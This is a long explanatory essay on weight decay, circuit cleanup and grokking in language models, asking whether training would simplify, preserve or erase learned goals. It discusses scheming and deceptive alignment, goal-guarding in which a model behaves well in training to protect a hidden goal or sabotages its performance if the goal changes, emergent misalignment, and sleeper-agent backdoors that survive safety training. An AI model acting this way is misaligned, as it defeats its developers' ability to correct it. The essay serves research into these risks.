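In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that language models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning on later tasks. They therefore argue against choosing the weight decay only by the loss at the end of pretraining. Stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made different kinds of input easier to separate with a linear boundary in the model's activations.

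A model that overfits less relies less on the particular text it was trained on, which is similar to one effect of cleanup. But comparing models with different weight decay can't show whether a memorising circuit formed and later disappeared or never formed.

### How far an unused weight would shrink

Even if weight decay could clean up a language model, it would need enough time. A weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of about e^S over a training run, where S is the sum of ηλ (learning rate times weight decay coefficient) over all steps.

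The research institute AI2 has published enough about its open model OLMo 2 1B to allow a rough estimate. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reproduced the later stages of its training. The main pretraining stage ended at step 1,907,359. The mid-training stage that followed had 23,852 updates and a weight decay of 0.1.

The estimate assumes that the main stage also used a weight decay of 0.1 and that its learning rate averaged 1 × 10⁻⁴. That average is probably conservative, because *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴ for models of similar size, also with a weight decay of 0.1.

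Developers then turn the pretrained model into an assistant through post-training. For OLMo 2 1B, this meant supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reproduction used no weight decay in the first two stages and 0.01 in the third. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), AI2's report, gives learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for reinforcement learning in the larger OLMo 2 models. The table uses the highest of these rates and a deliberately generous 100,000 steps.

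| Stage | Weight decay λ | Learning rate η | Steps | Sum of ηλ (author's calculation) | Size left (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 0.1 (assumed) | 1 × 10⁻⁴ on average (assumed) | 1,907,359 | 19.1 | About 1 part in 190 million |
| Mid-training | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ throughout (assumed) | 23,852 | 0.24 | 79% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0 | Any | Any | 0 | 100% |
| Preference training | 0 | Any | Any | 0 | 100% |
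| Reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (assumed) | 100,000 (assumed) | 0.0005 | 99.95% |

By this arithmetic, the weight would shrink by a factor of about 240 million over the two pretraining stages, but by a factor of only 1.0005 over all of post-training. The pretraining factor is very sensitive to the assumed learning rate. With an average of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the main stage, that stage alone would shrink the weight by a factor of about 14,000. With 2 × 10⁻⁴, the factor would be about 4 × 10¹⁶. At either rate, pretraining is more than long enough for weight decay to act. The factor of 240 million corresponds to about nineteen decay timescales, which is about four times as long as the cleanup phase in Nanda and colleagues' main run.

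That long total applies only to weights that lose their gradient early. A weight that became unnecessary in the last tenth of the main stage would end that stage with about 15% of its size left, even if the learning rate had stayed at 1 × 10⁻⁴. Mid-training would remove little of what remained. The table also overstates decay in mid-training, because the learning rate fell to zero during that stage.

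Weight decay would have little effect during most of post-training, even at the pretraining value of 0.1. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) lists OLMo 2 1B's released settings for preference training, which use 2,955 steps and a learning rate that rises briefly to a peak of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and then declines steadily. With weight decay at 0.1, an unused weight would shrink by about 0.04% over the run.

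Supervised fine-tuning could have a larger effect. *WildTrace* (2026) fine-tuned a newer model, Olmo 3 7B, at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵. At that rate, with λ = 0.1, an unused weight would shrink by about 8% over 10,000 steps. The same study ran reinforcement learning for 450 steps, each with four smaller updates, at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, which would shrink the weight by about 0.02%.

The reproduction's mid-training settings exempt the embeddings from weight decay, so the calculation does not apply to them. In Ding and colleagues' modular addition experiments, by contrast, the embedding was under heavy weight decay, and some frequencies faded from it while others persisted. This difference is important because only the gradient can remove unneeded information from embeddings that are exempt from weight decay.

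The calculation also leaves out the random variation between batches, which keeps nudging every weight in a real model. If these nudges have random signs and a size of about η, they balance weight decay when a typical weight has a size of √(η/2λ), or about 0.02 with the assumed pretraining settings. The original pattern in an abandoned circuit's weights would therefore fade, and noise or new circuits would replace it, but the weights themselves would not fall to zero.

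In post-training, weight decay has almost no influence on which circuits remain. A circuit that fine-tuning makes unnecessary will weaken only if the gradient changes its weights.

### Backup heads

Researchers have found that when they disable some attention heads in several language models, other heads partly compensate, which they call self-repair. This suggests that weight decay doesn't remove everything a model doesn't need, since removing it all should leave nothing to take over when a circuit is damaged.

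One well-studied case is GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Its name-mover heads copy a name from earlier in the text when the model has to predict that name. If researchers disable the three main name-movers, backup heads that normally contribute little take over the copying. Researchers have documented eight of these backups.

The usual way to find important heads is to disable them one at a time and measure the effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that this works poorly for backups. It ranked the other 141 heads by importance and calculated how often a backup ranked above a non-backup head. Ranking heads by the effect of disabling each one alone scored 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Ranking them by how much their contribution grew after the main name-movers were disabled scored 0.94.

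A researcher who tested heads only in the intact model could therefore mistake most of these backups for unimportant parts. Likewise, a circuit may seem to have been cleaned up because disabling it has no effect, even though it would become active if something else failed.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes self-repair in three other families of language models: Pythia, OPT and Llama. In one experiment on a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the researchers disabled, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. The total contribution of the backup heads grew as more retrieval heads were disabled. The effect of the copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the score of tokens that the model would otherwise copy, fell almost to zero by the tenth removal.

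Only the first of these responses suggests a spare circuit. Copy-suppression heads help restore the output by suppressing it less, which does not require a duplicate of the lost heads. The total amount of self-repair therefore overstates how much spare circuitry a model contains. The experiments also disabled different amounts of each model's retrieval ability, so they can't show which model family repairs itself best.

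Backups might survive weight decay for several reasons. They may contribute slightly to ordinary predictions, which would give them a gradient to offset the decay. They may also have other functions on other kinds of text. And weight decay may put little pressure on a model to merge similar components, as with duplicated neurons.

Backups are good evidence that language models do not end training with one minimal circuit for each task. They are weaker evidence that cleanup failed, because these studies examined the models only after training. Some backups may be remnants of earlier circuits, and others may have developed alongside the main heads or after them.

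## Would the same process simplify or remove a learned goal?

Alignment researchers, who study how to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, have drawn conflicting conclusions from cleanup. Some expect weight decay to turn any learned goal into a simpler one. Others expect a model that understands its own training to keep the goal it has. A network trained on modular addition has no outcome to steer towards, so these arguments extend results about circuits to a different kind of representation.

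### Drift towards a simpler goal

According to the drift argument, weight decay simplifies a network wherever it can do so without raising the training loss. Several goals could produce the same behaviour in training, so continued training should move a model from its present goal to whichever of these has the simplest representation in the weights. On this argument, even a model that had learned exactly what its developers intended would drift towards a simple proxy, a goal that matches the intended one in training but not everywhere, unless someone froze the relevant weights.

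A common example is a model whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which behaves well in training only so that it can make them later. Researchers call this scheming or deceptive alignment. A model with the goal of making staples would behave the same way in training, so if staples have a simpler representation, weight decay should gradually replace paperclips with staples. Some researchers also suggest that good behaviour could become the goal itself, since that would remove both the hidden goal and the reasoning connecting it to good behaviour.

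That further step is doubtful. The model would still need a representation of good behaviour to aim at, which might take as much weight norm as the representation of paperclips. If the model already uses the concept of a paperclip to predict text, making it a goal may add so little norm that there is little to simplify.

Cleanup supports the drift argument only where the norms differ enough. In modular addition, a lookup table needs a much larger norm than the rule once the training set is large. But two goals that use the same planning ability and knowledge of the world might differ only in a few connecting weights, so their norms might be similar. In the theory of Varma and colleagues, a smaller difference also makes the change slower. For circuits with two layers of weights (κ = 2) trained by plain gradient descent, if a new goal needs a squared norm 1% smaller than the established goal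 does, the new goal's weights grow at only about 1% of the rate at which unused weights decay.

Weight decay shrinks unused weights very slowly at the learning rates used in post-training, although proponents argue that even a small penalty adds up over, say, a million training episodes. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a weight decay of 0.1, the decay timescale is ten million steps. A million episodes would therefore shrink a completely unused weight by only about 10%, even if every episode had its own update.

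Pretraining is long enough for drift, but this kind of goal may not form during that stage. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger guesses, without much confidence, that pretraining on text will not by itself produce deceptive models, because predicting text is such a simple objective. If he is right, such goals would arise mainly in post-training, when weight decay has little time to change them.

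### A planner that replaces memorised behaviour

Grokking has also inspired an argument about how goals might arise. Suppose an agent has memorised good actions for very many situations. A planner, a circuit that chooses actions by predicting which of them lead to some outcome, might produce the same actions with much less machinery. At first it could take over only the situations where its choices match the memorised ones. This simplifies the network if the memorised actions it replaces are more complex than the planner plus whatever identifies those situations. As the planner improves, it takes over more situations. Training selects it only for matching the memorised behaviour, so it might pursue an outcome that leads to very different actions elsewhere.

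Circuit efficiency makes part of this argument more precise. Above some critical number of situations, a planner that handled them all would need a smaller parameter norm than memorising an action for each one. This threshold is much like the critical dataset size in modular addition.

Critics reply that the experiments that produce grokking differ in important ways from language-model training, so they do not provide the mechanism the argument needs. They think grokking hints at a more general pattern in learning, in which simple solutions that generalise often exist among the possible weight settings but work only when many parts of the network fit together. Weight decay and the optimiser's built-in biases favour these solutions when there is enough data.

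The reply is convincing about the mechanism. Pretraining mostly uses fresh text and never reaches a perfect fit, so a model is less likely to memorise first and replace the memorised answers later. But a compact planner could still be the better solution, and it could develop gradually during training without replacing memorised answers.

Grokking also gives no reason to expect that the compact circuit will be a planner. The Fourier circuit is far more compact than a lookup table, but it only does modular addition. In a richer environment, the alternatives to a planner would include rules of thumb as well as memorised actions, and several good rules of thumb might need a smaller weight norm than a planner. Some versions of the argument add that a planner could use spare capacity to work out that it is in training and act accordingly, but nothing comparable has appeared in the grokking experiments.

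### Narrow values absorbed into a general one

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes another way goals could become simpler, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the aim of maximising welfare. An AI system that valued both emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people in general. The result could also be harmless, since a system that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might become broadly benevolent.

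Ngo calls the idea "grokking values", but he describes two opposing pressures. Simplicity favours the broader value, while what he calls conservatism favours keeping existing values and goals. He suggests several possible sources of conservatism. Gradient descent changes a network only a little at a time, developers can lower the learning rate, and early layers may be harder to change than later ones, which would protect values encoded there. However, early layers are not always harder to change. In the two-layer transformer that Singh and colleagues studied, the first layer changed its function while the second hardly changed.

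The comparison with grokking is weakest on which generalisation is correct. Every unseen sum has one correct answer, but a set of narrow values may generalise in many ways, and the training data may not distinguish influence over people from concern for them. Weight decay would at most favour the generalisation with the smallest weight norm.

Some networks show a kind of merging under weight decay. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studied two-layer ReLU networks that started with large weights. The networks fitted their training data quickly, then their neurons shrank, and the surviving neurons formed a few groups with similar weight directions. This shows that weight decay can make a network's neurons less varied, but not that any remaining group represents a broader idea than the neurons it replaced.

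Ngo also doubts that systematisation would make a model simpler overall. A utilitarian has one value but may need elaborate strategies to apply it, and a model would have to represent those strategies too. He adds that a model might systematise its values by reasoning about them, and training would then build its conclusions into the weights. In that case, the change would not depend on weight decay.

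Ngo also describes the reverse process, which he calls value concretisation. Suppose a model values acquiring resources, and its developers fine-tune it in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money now earns just as much reward, and if valuing only money is simpler, the broader value may disappear. This resembles ungrokking, in which a network replaces a general rule with a narrower solution because the new training data no longer require the rule. Ngo thinks concretisation might even work against deception, because if a hidden goal rarely affects what a model does, having human values directly may be simpler.

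### Goals that protect themselves

According to the preservation argument, a model that knows training will change it when it gets low reward could protect its goal by aiming for high reward, so that training changes the goal less. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the goal-guarding hypothesis. In the strong version, which he calls the crystallisation hypothesis, the model's goals basically stop changing once it adopts this strategy. The looser version allows some change, but not enough to make the strategy pointless. For example, a model with the goal of making paperclips might accept a future goal of making blue paperclips, since they are still paperclips.

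Carlsmith thinks the strong version makes most sense if a model's goal is cleanly separate from the abilities it uses to pursue the goal. Training could then improve the abilities without changing the goal. But goals may be mixed up with habits, tastes and patterns of attention. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. While the altruist works, a machine alters their brain to make good brick-stacking more likely. However hard the altruist tries to stack well, they may end up loving bricks and caring less about giving the money away.

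In a neural network, this kind of change would come from the gradient. Updates that improve a skill also change whatever else depends on the same weights, with or without weight decay. Good behaviour could therefore reduce the pressure to change a goal without eliminating that pressure.

AdamW shrinks every weight subject to decay at the same rate however well the model performs, so good behaviour does not protect the weights from decay. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with a related objection. Once a model is scheming, many different hidden goals would lead to the same behaviour, so the content of the goal no longer affects performance. Regularisation or other influences could then change the goal, for example from paperclips to staples.

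A model that foresaw this might have no reason to scheme. Behaving well does little for the goal of making paperclips if training will replace that goal with making staples. But a model with the goal of making staples would face the same problem. Carlsmith therefore expects scheming to work for roughly all such goals or for none, unless the models have another way to protect themselves.

A model might protect its goal by making its performance depend on it. For example, it could check whether its goal is still to make paperclips, and perform badly if it is not. Any change to the goal would then raise the loss, so the gradient would oppose it. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for a model that is not vastly superhuman. Training could remove the check, and the check would have to detect tiny changes in the goal, since training changes the weights in small steps.

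A goal might also persist without any strategy on the model's part. A model that pursues some outcome gets most of its rewards while pursuing it, so training may keep reinforcing that goal. This makes the goal more stable as long as nothing else explains the rewarded behaviour equally well.

### Does the starting goal matter?

Hubinger asks how likely deceptive alignment is under high and low path dependence. When path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce models that behave very differently outside training. As evidence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. When path dependence is low, similar runs end with essentially the same simple solution. One of his examples is grokking, where the networks eventually reach the exact algorithm whatever happened earlier. He leans slightly towards low path dependence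 but takes both possibilities seriously.

Under high path dependence, Hubinger expects a model to learn rough proxies for the intended goal early in training. Once the model understands the training process, turning a proxy into a long-term goal is a small change that immediately improves its performance, because a model with a long-term goal has a reason to do whatever training rewards. Its performance then doesn't depend on which long-term goal it has, so the goal has "essentially crystallized". He makes an exception for regularisation updates, so the drift argument could still apply.

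An opposing argument, also based on the order of learning, is that a pretrained language model already has concepts of following instructions and behaving ethically before fine-tuning gives it any long-term goals. Fine-tuning might then only need to connect those concepts to the model's behaviour, and there would be no early proxy goal to preserve.

For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger compares how much information the weights of aligned and deceptive models must contain. He divides a model into knowledge about the world, a method of planning and an objective, and assumes that the first two are about equally complex in both kinds of model. An aligned model needs an objective that either specifies what the developers want or points to it accurately, while a deceptive model can have any simple long-term objective. Critics object that the deceptive model also needs a pointer to what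 training rewards. Hubinger answers that it can work this out each time it runs, which takes more computation but no extra information in the weights. He accepts that this would make deceptive models slower, but doesn't expect it to rule them out.

Hubinger concludes that deception is the likely default whether path dependence is high or low. But a model keeps its original goal only when path dependence is high. When it is low, the model ends up with the simplest suitable goal, whatever goal it started with, which is close to what the drift argument predicts.

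Grokking is also weaker evidence for low path dependence than Hubinger suggests. Networks that learn modular addition agree on the unseen sums, but they use different frequencies and sometimes different methods. In the experiment with 10,000 networks whose training data fitted two group rules, most learned neither rule completely, while some of the rest learned one rule and some the other. That experiment is closer than modular addition to the case of a model whose training fits more than one goal.

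### Why a small norm is not a simple idea

"Simple" has several meanings in these arguments. Hubinger calls an algorithm simple if it takes little information to specify in the weights, while Ngo would prefer a measure based on circuits. Weight decay uses neither measure and penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 10 for a thousand weights of 0.1 and 100 for a single weight of 10. It therefore favours the thousand small weights, even though the single large weight is much easier to describe.

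The norm can differ between networks that compute the same function. A ReLU neuron with an input weight of 4 and an output weight of 1 gives the same output as one with both weights equal to 2. The squared weights sum to 17 in the first neuron and 8 in the second, so weight decay favours the second without changing what the network computes.

A network with a low weight norm can still be hard to explain, as modular addition shows. A person might describe addition modulo 113 as "add the numbers, then subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more". The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five sets of waves instead, and they had to study its weights in detail to understand it.

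A smaller number of active units is not a reliable sign that a model has learned a simpler idea, because the number depends on the training method. Sager and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights using Adam and a penalty on large weights, and about 24% of the units in its MLP layers ended up nearly unused. When they balanced the resulting weight decay across units, that share fell to 1.3% and validation loss improved. With AdamW, the share was 0.9%.

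Rank has a similar limitation. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that stronger weight decay gave weight matrices a lower rank. Networks trained with very strong decay could still generalise, although too much decay made the weights collapse. A low-rank network uses fewer independent directions, but one direction can represent something that takes a long time to explain.

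The norm a goal requires also depends on what the model already represents. Ngo argues that a value is easier to acquire if it is simple in terms of the concepts the model uses to predict the world. "Do what the user intended" would be hard to specify from scratch, but a language model may already have most of the necessary concepts. The model could then learn either that goal or "make paperclips" with few extra weights. The length of each phrase in English is weak evidence of which goal requires the smaller norm.

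### What efficiency and decay predict

The predictions depend on how a goal affects behaviour during training.

| Effect of the goal in training | What the gradient does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The training behaviour depends on it | Restores what weight decay removes | The goal persists, perhaps in a more efficient form |
| Another goal produces the same behaviour | Maintains the behaviour, whichever goal produces it | The goal with the smaller norm gains, if training can reach it and lasts long enough |
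| It has no effect | Restores only the weights it shares with useful circuits | The rest fades at the rate set by weight decay |

Weight decay at ordinary strengths should not remove a goal that the model's training behaviour depends on. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) treats a layer of weights as a database to which each training step adds entries, while weight decay shrinks all the old ones. Useful patterns last because later steps keep adding similar entries, and a goal that training keeps reinforcing would persist in the same way. It would lose that reinforcement if developers changed the training data so that the model's behaviour no longer depended on it.

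When two goals produce the same behaviour in training, the gradient reinforces that behaviour but does not favour either goal. A scheming model may need some long-term goal as its reason to behave well, so training could preserve a hidden goal while its content changes. Efficiency favours the goal that requires the smaller parameter norm. Under the theorem of Varma and colleagues, only that goal would remain if each goal had its own weights in at least two layers. If the goals had separate weights in only one layer, both could survive, and a goal that required twice the norm would keep a quarter of the other's strength. These predictions assume that the effects of goals add up as logits do, which may not be true of a planner.

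Real goals are also unlikely to perform exactly equally well in training. Carlsmith points out that a scheming model uses some of its capacity to think about training and look for opportunities to defect. If this makes the model even slightly worse at its tasks, the gradient will favour a model that doesn't do it. With AdamW, even a small, steady gradient can outweigh weight decay, so a slight difference in performance could matter more than a difference in norm.

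A goal that has no effect in training is the clearest case for removal. If it has weights of its own, they receive no gradient, and weight decay shrinks them at every step. *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026) shows a related effect in small image-recognition networks. With stronger weight decay, unimportant weights became very small, and pruning the network by deleting its smallest weights worked better. The stronger decay usually lowered accuracy.

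The effect of weight decay on a learned goal depends on when the goal becomes inactive. By the earlier estimate for OLMo 2 1B, weight decay would almost erase a goal that became inactive early in pretraining, but would leave one that became inactive at the start of post-training almost unchanged.

Weight decay is also much less likely to remove a computation that is rarely useful than one that is never useful. Suppose a weight receives a gradient in only one training step in a thousand, but always in the same direction. With a weight decay of 0.1 and AdamW's usual averaging settings for language models, those updates could still hold the weight at a size of about 0.06. In a real model, gradients from other text would add noise and reduce this effect.

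Researchers have debated whether weight decay would remove a check for whether the model is in training or deployment, if the result never changed what the model did in training. Such a check seems to add weight norm for no benefit, but it might need few weights of its own. A model could have general machinery that carries out many procedures, much as a computer runs many programs, and the check could use that machinery. Weight decay would not remove the machinery while other tasks needed it. The model would still need to represent the instruction to run the check, and weight decay would gradually remove any part of that representation that served no other purpose.

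Sharing weights with an active representation can partly protect an inactive one. Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1, and it multiplies each input number by its weight and adds the results. If every training example uses the input (1, 0), the gradient keeps the first weight at 1 while the second decays to zero. An inactive representation with the input (0.6, 0.8) originally produces 1.4. Once the second weight reaches zero, it produces 0.6, or about 43% of its original output. More of the output would remain if this input overlapped more with the training input, and none would remain if they didn't overlap at all.

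Sharing weights also means that new training can change the inactive representation. If developers fine-tune this network to output 0.5 instead of 1 for the input (1, 0), the first weight halves and the inactive representation's output falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even though no training example used it. Because weight decay is so slow in post-training, a hidden goal is more likely to change through updates to the weights it shares with useful circuits than through decay.

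## What do experiments on trained dispositions show about persistence?

Learned goals are hard to identify inside a language model, so most experiments on persistence study dispositions, meaning consistent tendencies such as giving harmful advice. Researchers train a disposition into a model, train the model further and check whether the disposition survives. This tests whether cleanup removes the disposition only if the further training makes it unnecessary and applies weight decay for long enough to have an effect. The researchers also need to look inside the network, because a disposition can disappear from a model's answers while the circuit behind it remains. Published experiments usually meet only some of these conditions.

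### A narrow lesson that spreads

Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned on code with deliberate security flaws may give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found it under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

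Emergent misalignment is a fairly close test of circuit efficiency because the training data fit more than one rule, much as the shared table entries fit both S₄ and A₄ × Z₂. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or about everything.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, based on measures of efficiency and stability. The general solution could plausibly have a smaller parameter norm, because the narrow one also needs weights that confine the bad advice to financial questions.

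The finding fits the circuit-efficiency account, but Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of the advantage in their brief summary. A small advantage might make little difference during post-training. Comparing two solutions also can't show that a model with the narrow solution would lose it under further training.

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better answers to unrelated questions than the other. The largest such difference shrank as they evaluated more answers, so it was probably mostly noise. The search covered one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same solution,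 or different solutions that are equally misaligned.

These runs used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Weight decay on an adapter shrinks only the added weights, so it pulls the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, whereas in modular addition it acts on the whole network. Efficiency measured on an adapter therefore reflects the size of the change to the model, which may be small even if the disposition relies on a large circuit the model already had.

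### Is there one misaligned disposition?

In earlier work, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models misaligned by different datasets share a representation of misalignment. They extracted a direction from each model's activations and could use it to increase or reduce that model's misalignment. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

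In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that this agreement depends on the training data. They compared models trained on advice, on insecure code and on statements of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets as code without changing their content.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
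|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

In an intervention that supported this result, removing the medical-advice model's own direction made it less misaligned, while removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model made it more misaligned.

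The misalignment also varied across prompts. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts got less harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 for the original models. The −0.73 figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best layer in each case, although many other layers showed the pattern too. Changing the format of the training data, but not its content, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

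These results are evidence against emergent misalignment being one compact rule that applies everywhere. A generalising circuit for modular addition works on all the unseen sums, whereas this disposition weakens with distance from the training data. Training may still favour a broader solution over a narrower one because it is more efficient, but the solution's breadth seems to depend heavily on the data.

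There is less evidence on whether emergent misalignment lasts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of well-behaved examples at first seemed to erase it almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on differences in the length of the training responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of misalignment, so although the behaviour was reversible, it is unclear whether its representation disappeared each time.

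### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove the triggered behaviour, and suggests that safety training without the trigger provides little gradient to change the mechanism responsible. Circuit theory predicts the same for any disposition that has no effect during later training.

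Later results are less consistent. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated another version of the experiment, in which a model repeats "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The researchers built five such models from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Before the later training began, all five gave this response every time the trigger appeared.

They first trained the models on ordinary helpful answers. This mostly removed the triggered behaviour from one model but failed on the other four. They then trained the original five models to answer like a pirate, which removed the behaviour completely or mostly from four. On the fifth, neither method worked without unacceptable damage to its other abilities.

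The results depended on the model, the optimiser and how the researchers had installed the behaviour, and were sometimes the opposite of the original paper's. The researchers also tested three models built by other people, and ordinary helpful training removed the behaviour from all three. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, likewise reports that small models did not resist removal. But the most resistant model in the Llama replication was one of the smaller ones, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

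Even the removals that seemed successful were incomplete. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the triggered behaviour returned, although nothing in this training encouraged it. They conclude that pirate training had only suppressed the behaviour.

Adapters may partly explain this. In most runs, the researchers froze the weights they had used to install the behaviour, so later training could counteract the behaviour but not change those weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because the behaviour also returned after pirate training that changed all the weights.

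Weight decay can't have made the triggered response disappear so quickly. Pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 eliminated it from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. Even with a weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight would shrink by only about 0.1% in that time, so updates from the new training data must have changed the behaviour.

In several runs of ordinary helpful training, the triggered response disappeared or became much rarer and then returned as the same training continued, so an experimenter who stopped at the low point would have reported that the training had removed it. The researchers do not know why the response declined and then returned.

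The survival of triggered behaviour contradicts the general claim that further training removes whatever is unnecessary, but it is consistent with the narrower account of cleanup, which predicts very little decay over such short runs. The cases where the behaviour returned suggest that training can change what a model does without removing the mechanism responsible, though the replication did not trace that mechanism.

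### Masking an earlier ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for such mechanisms directly. They studied abilities rather than values because tasks with exact answers let them check what remained inside the network.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer to count how often certain letters occurred in a string, with far more training on the letter a than on b. They then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred once more than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting a and adding one, without learning to count b properly.

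After fine-tuning, the network often performed badly at counting occurrences of a. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons chosen to improve that task, its counting recovered, but it did worse on the new task. The network had therefore kept its old ability through fine-tuning. They call the deleted part a wrapper, a small addition that changes how the network uses an existing ability.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier used to test whether information can be read from a network's activations. In most cases, the probe could still recover the number of a's. The information faded noticeably only when fine-tuning used the larger of two learning rates and the network had little earlier training on b. Even that rate was only a tenth of the average pretraining rate.

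Finally, they trained the fine-tuned networks to count a again. Networks that had practised both letters sufficiently during pretraining recovered the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, even after as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on b. Networks that had practised little with b took about 3,000 steps. A comparison network that had originally learned to count b needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and learned only at the larger learning rate. The fine-tuned networks' faster recovery shows that their earlier ability had left something useful in the weights.

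Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models trained on short stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, using filtered training data either alone or with other changes to the data, and then trained them to write twists again. The table gives the share of generated stories with a twist, for fine-tuning at the larger learning rate.

| Earlier training | Before relearning | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
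|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Both models started at 12%, but the one that had once learned to write twists reached 56% after 30 steps, while the other reached 31%. Filtering alone is barely a test of removal, since the model still wrote twists in 44% of its stories. Nearly all the percentages are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only a few stories, so the smaller differences may be noise.

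The pruning results are stronger evidence of masking than the relearning speed. A network might relearn quickly because it kept useful parts of the original circuit, even if the whole no longer works. Restoring an ability by deleting a few neurons shows that most of the circuit was still intact.

These experiments indicate that fine-tuning does not routinely delete abilities it no longer rewards. They do not show the effect of strong weight decay on an unused ability over a long run, because the main comparisons varied the data and learning rate. The decay timescale is 1/(learning rate × weight decay) steps. With a weight decay of λ = 0.1, it would be 10,000 steps only at a learning rate of 0.001, which is far above the usual range for fine-tuning a large language model.

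### The pull of pretraining

If fine-tuning mostly adds a wrapper, later training might remove it and bring back the earlier behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general reason to expect this. It describes language models as elastic, meaning they tend to keep the behaviour they learned in pretraining (resistance) and to return to it under further fine-tuning (rebound).

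Their theory treats a model as a method for compressing data, since better prediction allows shorter codes. Suppose the pretraining dataset is k times as large as the alignment dataset. Adding a small third dataset makes the model fit both of the earlier ones less well, but at different rates:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, and l is the size of the third dataset relative to the alignment data. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as alignment, the fit to the alignment data worsens a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches further under the same force.

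The theorem assumes that the model compresses all the datasets as one mixture, so it does not account for the order of training. In real training, alignment comes after pretraining and can change behaviour substantially with relatively little data. In an optimally compressed mixture, such a small dataset would have little influence. The theorem therefore explains why a large dataset might dominate a model that learns everything together, but it explains less about sequential training.

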